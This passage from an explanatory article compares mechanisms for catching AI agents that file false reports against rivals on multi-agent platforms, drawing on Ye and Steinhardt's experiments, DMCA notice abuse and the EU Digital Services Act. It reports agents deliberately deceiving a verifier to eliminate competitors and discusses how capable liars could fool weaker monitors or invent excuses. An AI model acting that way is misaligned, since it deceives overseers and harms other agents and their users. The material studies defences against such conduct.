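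The proof also applies to an honest agent that errs at a constant rate. If one report in ten is wrong, the agent's score is 0.73 after ten reports, 0.60 after 30 and 0.36 after 100. That may not matter much in 15 rounds, but on a permanent platform, reports from the most active honest agents would gradually stop counting unless old mistakes expired. An accurate report that the verifier wrongly rejects also lowers the score, just as a lie would.

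### Which mechanism worked best

When both removed the same share of violators, the best mechanism removed half as many compliant agents as Naive did. Ye and Steinhardt also rated each mechanism by how well it removed violators while sparing compliant agents over the whole run. A rating of 1 matches random removal, and higher is better. The table shows six of the 12 settings.

| Violators | Simulation | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
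|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on bad data | Marketing | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Fine-tuned on bad data | Chatbots | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
| Fine-tuned on bad data | Fishing | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Told outright to abuse reports | Marketing | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Told outright to abuse reports | Chatbots | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
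| Told outright to abuse reports | Fishing | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

Backfire ranked first in five of the 12 settings, more often than any alternative. In all five, the violators' prompt either hinted at abusing the system or told them to do it. They lied so often that removing agents whose reports the verifier rejected quickly removed the violators. But with fine-tuned chatbot agents, Backfire did worse than chance, because it also removed honest agents whose reports were rejected.

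EscRepVote came first in only four of the 12 settings, but it came second in seven others and never did badly. An operator who doesn't know what kind of violator to expect would therefore do better with EscRepVote. In eight settings, it also needed less work from the verifier than Checked did.

Small gaps between mechanisms may be due to chance. When Ye and Steinhardt retested EscRepVote with the same penalty but half as many seeds, its rating against fine-tuned marketing agents was 3.40 instead of 2.76.

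The experiment also provides little evidence about differences in capability, because the compliant and non-compliant agents in each run were built on the same base model. A more capable liar might write accusations that fool the verifier, which was a far smaller model than the agents. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that their agents did not attack the verifier directly. An honest but less capable agent might misjudge so many posts that EscRepVote stops counting its reports.

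Removed agents also could not come back. On a real platform, a liar who opened a new account would start again at 2/3 and could immediately trigger another check.

### Paying agents to check one another

*Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2018) deals with new accounts by starting them with no tokens, which agents need in order to post. Newcomers can earn tokens by checking other agents' posts before publication.

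Suppose one post in five breaks a norm by accident. An agent that finds a violation receives five tokens, so it earns one token per check on average, which is the price of a post. The tokens come from another agent picked at random, so the operator pays nothing. Agents volunteer to check when they are running low on tokens. Alechina and colleagues prove that, in a large enough population of patient agents, this arrangement can be stable, with every post checked and no violation published.

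Perfect enforcement is impossible if agents break the norm on purpose. If checks caught every bad post, nobody would submit one. Checkers would then earn nothing and stop checking, and bad posts would be profitable again. The operator can at best keep violations rare. If a bad post is worth 2 to its author and a good one is worth 1, the operator has half the posts checked. A bad post then earns 2 only half the time, so it is worth no more on average than a good one. To hold violations at 1%, the system gives whoever finds one 100 tokens, again taken from another agent picked at random. Because this reward comes on average only once in a hundred checks, cautious agents may be less willing to check than the model assumes.

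False reports gain nothing in this system, because Alechina and colleagues assume that whoever finds a violation can show evidence that others can check almost instantly. Even when a report succeeds, the post's author loses only the post, so reporting does not eliminate a competitor. The assumption about evidence suits a copied photograph better than a misleading advert. Two AI judges disagreed on 11% of the agents in the marketing simulation and 19% in the chatbot simulation.

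### When people file false notices

Copyright law gives people a similar way to remove competitors. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 protects a website that hosts other people's material from liability if the site promptly removes whatever a valid notice identifies. It is often safest for the site to remove the material first, much as Naive does, although the person who posted it can object and have it restored.

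Jennifer Urban and Laura Quilter found in 2006 that 57% of the notices asking Google to remove search links came from businesses targeting apparent competitors. Some of these notices may have been valid, since competitors do sometimes copy one another. In 2016, Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield studied a sample from more than 108 million requests, most of them automated. Nearly 30% were of questionable validity, and in about one in 25 the material did not match the work that the sender claimed. Many of these were probably software errors. In a 2023 lawsuit, by contrast, Google accused a group of deliberately sending false notices against more than 117,000 web addresses, using at least 65 accounts, to push competitors out of its search results.

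American law makes senders liable for false notices only if they knowingly misrepresent something. In *Rossi v. Motion Picture Association of America* (2004), a federal appeals court held that an honest belief protects the sender, even if the belief is unreasonable. Menlove's lawyers wanted a similar test for the haystack, and both tests have the same weakness, since a liar can claim to have been careless.

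The European Union's Digital Services Act relies less on proof of what the sender believed. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces Article 23, which covers people who "frequently submit notices or complaints that are manifestly unfounded". A platform must warn them and then stop processing their notices for a reasonable time. Like EscRepVote, this takes away the sender's influence but not their account. (Users who frequently post manifestly illegal content do lose access for a time.)

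When deciding whether to suspend a sender, the platform considers how many unfounded notices the sender has filed, what share of the sender's notices were unfounded, how serious the misuse was and, where it can tell, what the sender intended. Considering the share protects honest reporters who file many notices, whom EscRepVote would eventually ignore. Article 23 also applies to "individuals or entities", so a company that files false notices through thousands of AI agents would presumably face suspension itself. If only its agents were suspended, the company could replace each one.

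The Act also requires platforms to give priority to notices from "trusted flaggers" in their field of expertise. *Trusted flaggers*, by the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, lists the conditions for this status. An applicant must have expertise in finding illegal content, be independent of any platform, and submit notices diligently, accurately and objectively. There were 90 trusted flaggers in 22 countries by 6 November 2026, according to Jahangir (2026) in *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules*. They include child protection hotlines, but also copyright holders and private anti-piracy firms, which may have a commercial interest in what they report.

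The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft trusted flaggers guidelines* (2026) notes that platforms must still verify whether content reported by trusted flaggers is illegal, so priority does not guarantee removal. The draft's safeguards against abuse include annual reports by trusted flaggers and procedures for suspending or withdrawing their status, according to Pisonero Hernández's *European Commission seeks contributions on draft guidelines on trusted flaggers under DSA*.

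The conditions require independence from platforms but not from governments. In October 2026, the Commission proposed that Frontex, the EU's border agency, seek the status to report posts by people-smuggling networks. Jahangir reports that 28 rights organisations want the Commission to withdraw the plan because they fear it would weaken the Act's protection against government overreach. A record of accurate reports would not fully address that fear, since an agency can report accurately and still choose its targets for political reasons.

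### Can a platform judge intent?

A report may be false because the reporter lied or made a mistake, and a reported violation may have had a good reason. Slavkovik and colleagues distinguish four types of intentional violation and, as discussed alongside the worked model, propose treating some disobedience as a signal for reform.

| Type | Example | Reason offered | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct violation | A driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to save time | None that would justify it | Sanction, and a review of monitoring |
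| Justified exception | The taxi speeds because its passenger needs urgent medical care | A justification | Record the breach and waive the sanction |
| Civil disobedience | Activists openly post banned images that teach breast self-examination | A case for changing the rule | Sanction, and a record for those who review the rule |
| Trolling | An owner has a car speed everywhere to show that fines don't matter to the rich | None | Sanction, with no say in reform |

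All five of Ye and Steinhardt's mechanisms could remove the taxi with the sick passenger, because a report that it was speeding would be accurate. Under the proposal by Slavkovik and colleagues, an institution would first establish the breach and then ask for the agent's reasons. It would waive the sanction if the evidence supported a justification its policy accepts. An agent with a valid excuse, such as not knowing about the norm, would get a milder response. To count as civil disobedience, a violation must be public, and the agent must protest against the rule and be willing to accept the sanction. To count as trolling, a violation must also be public, and the agent must show signs such as boasting or wanting to be punished. Everything else counts as a direct violation.

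False reporters who hide their motive would therefore count as direct violators, not trolls, although they may do far more damage than a troll. They could also claim to have made a mistake. The classification depends heavily on what agents say about themselves, which again favours capable agents. A strong agent can invent a plausible excuse, while a weak agent that made an honest mistake may be unable to explain it and be classed as a direct violator. Slavkovik and colleagues have not tested the scheme, and they acknowledge that it assumes an institution that makes no errors. In practice, agents would need a way to appeal.

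Reading an agent's private reasoning would reveal its motive only sometimes. The fine-tuned agents occasionally wrote that they wanted to eliminate a rival, but others may have had the same motive without writing it down. The verifier in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* was given only the agents' actions, because a real platform would probably not have access to the reasoning of other companies' agents.

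An agent's choice of targets may be better evidence of whether its false reports are deliberate. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that future mechanisms could treat a report against a direct rival differently from one against a distant agent. An honest agent with poor judgment should be wrong about both at similar rates, while a strategic liar should mostly accuse rivals. This comparison is harder when agents see only the most popular posts, because even honest agents will then mainly report leading competitors. Ye and Steinhardt also propose that platforms occasionally require each agent to review another agent picked at random. If an agent judges those cases accurately but is often wrong about the rivals it chooses to report, poor judgment probably doesn't explain its errors.
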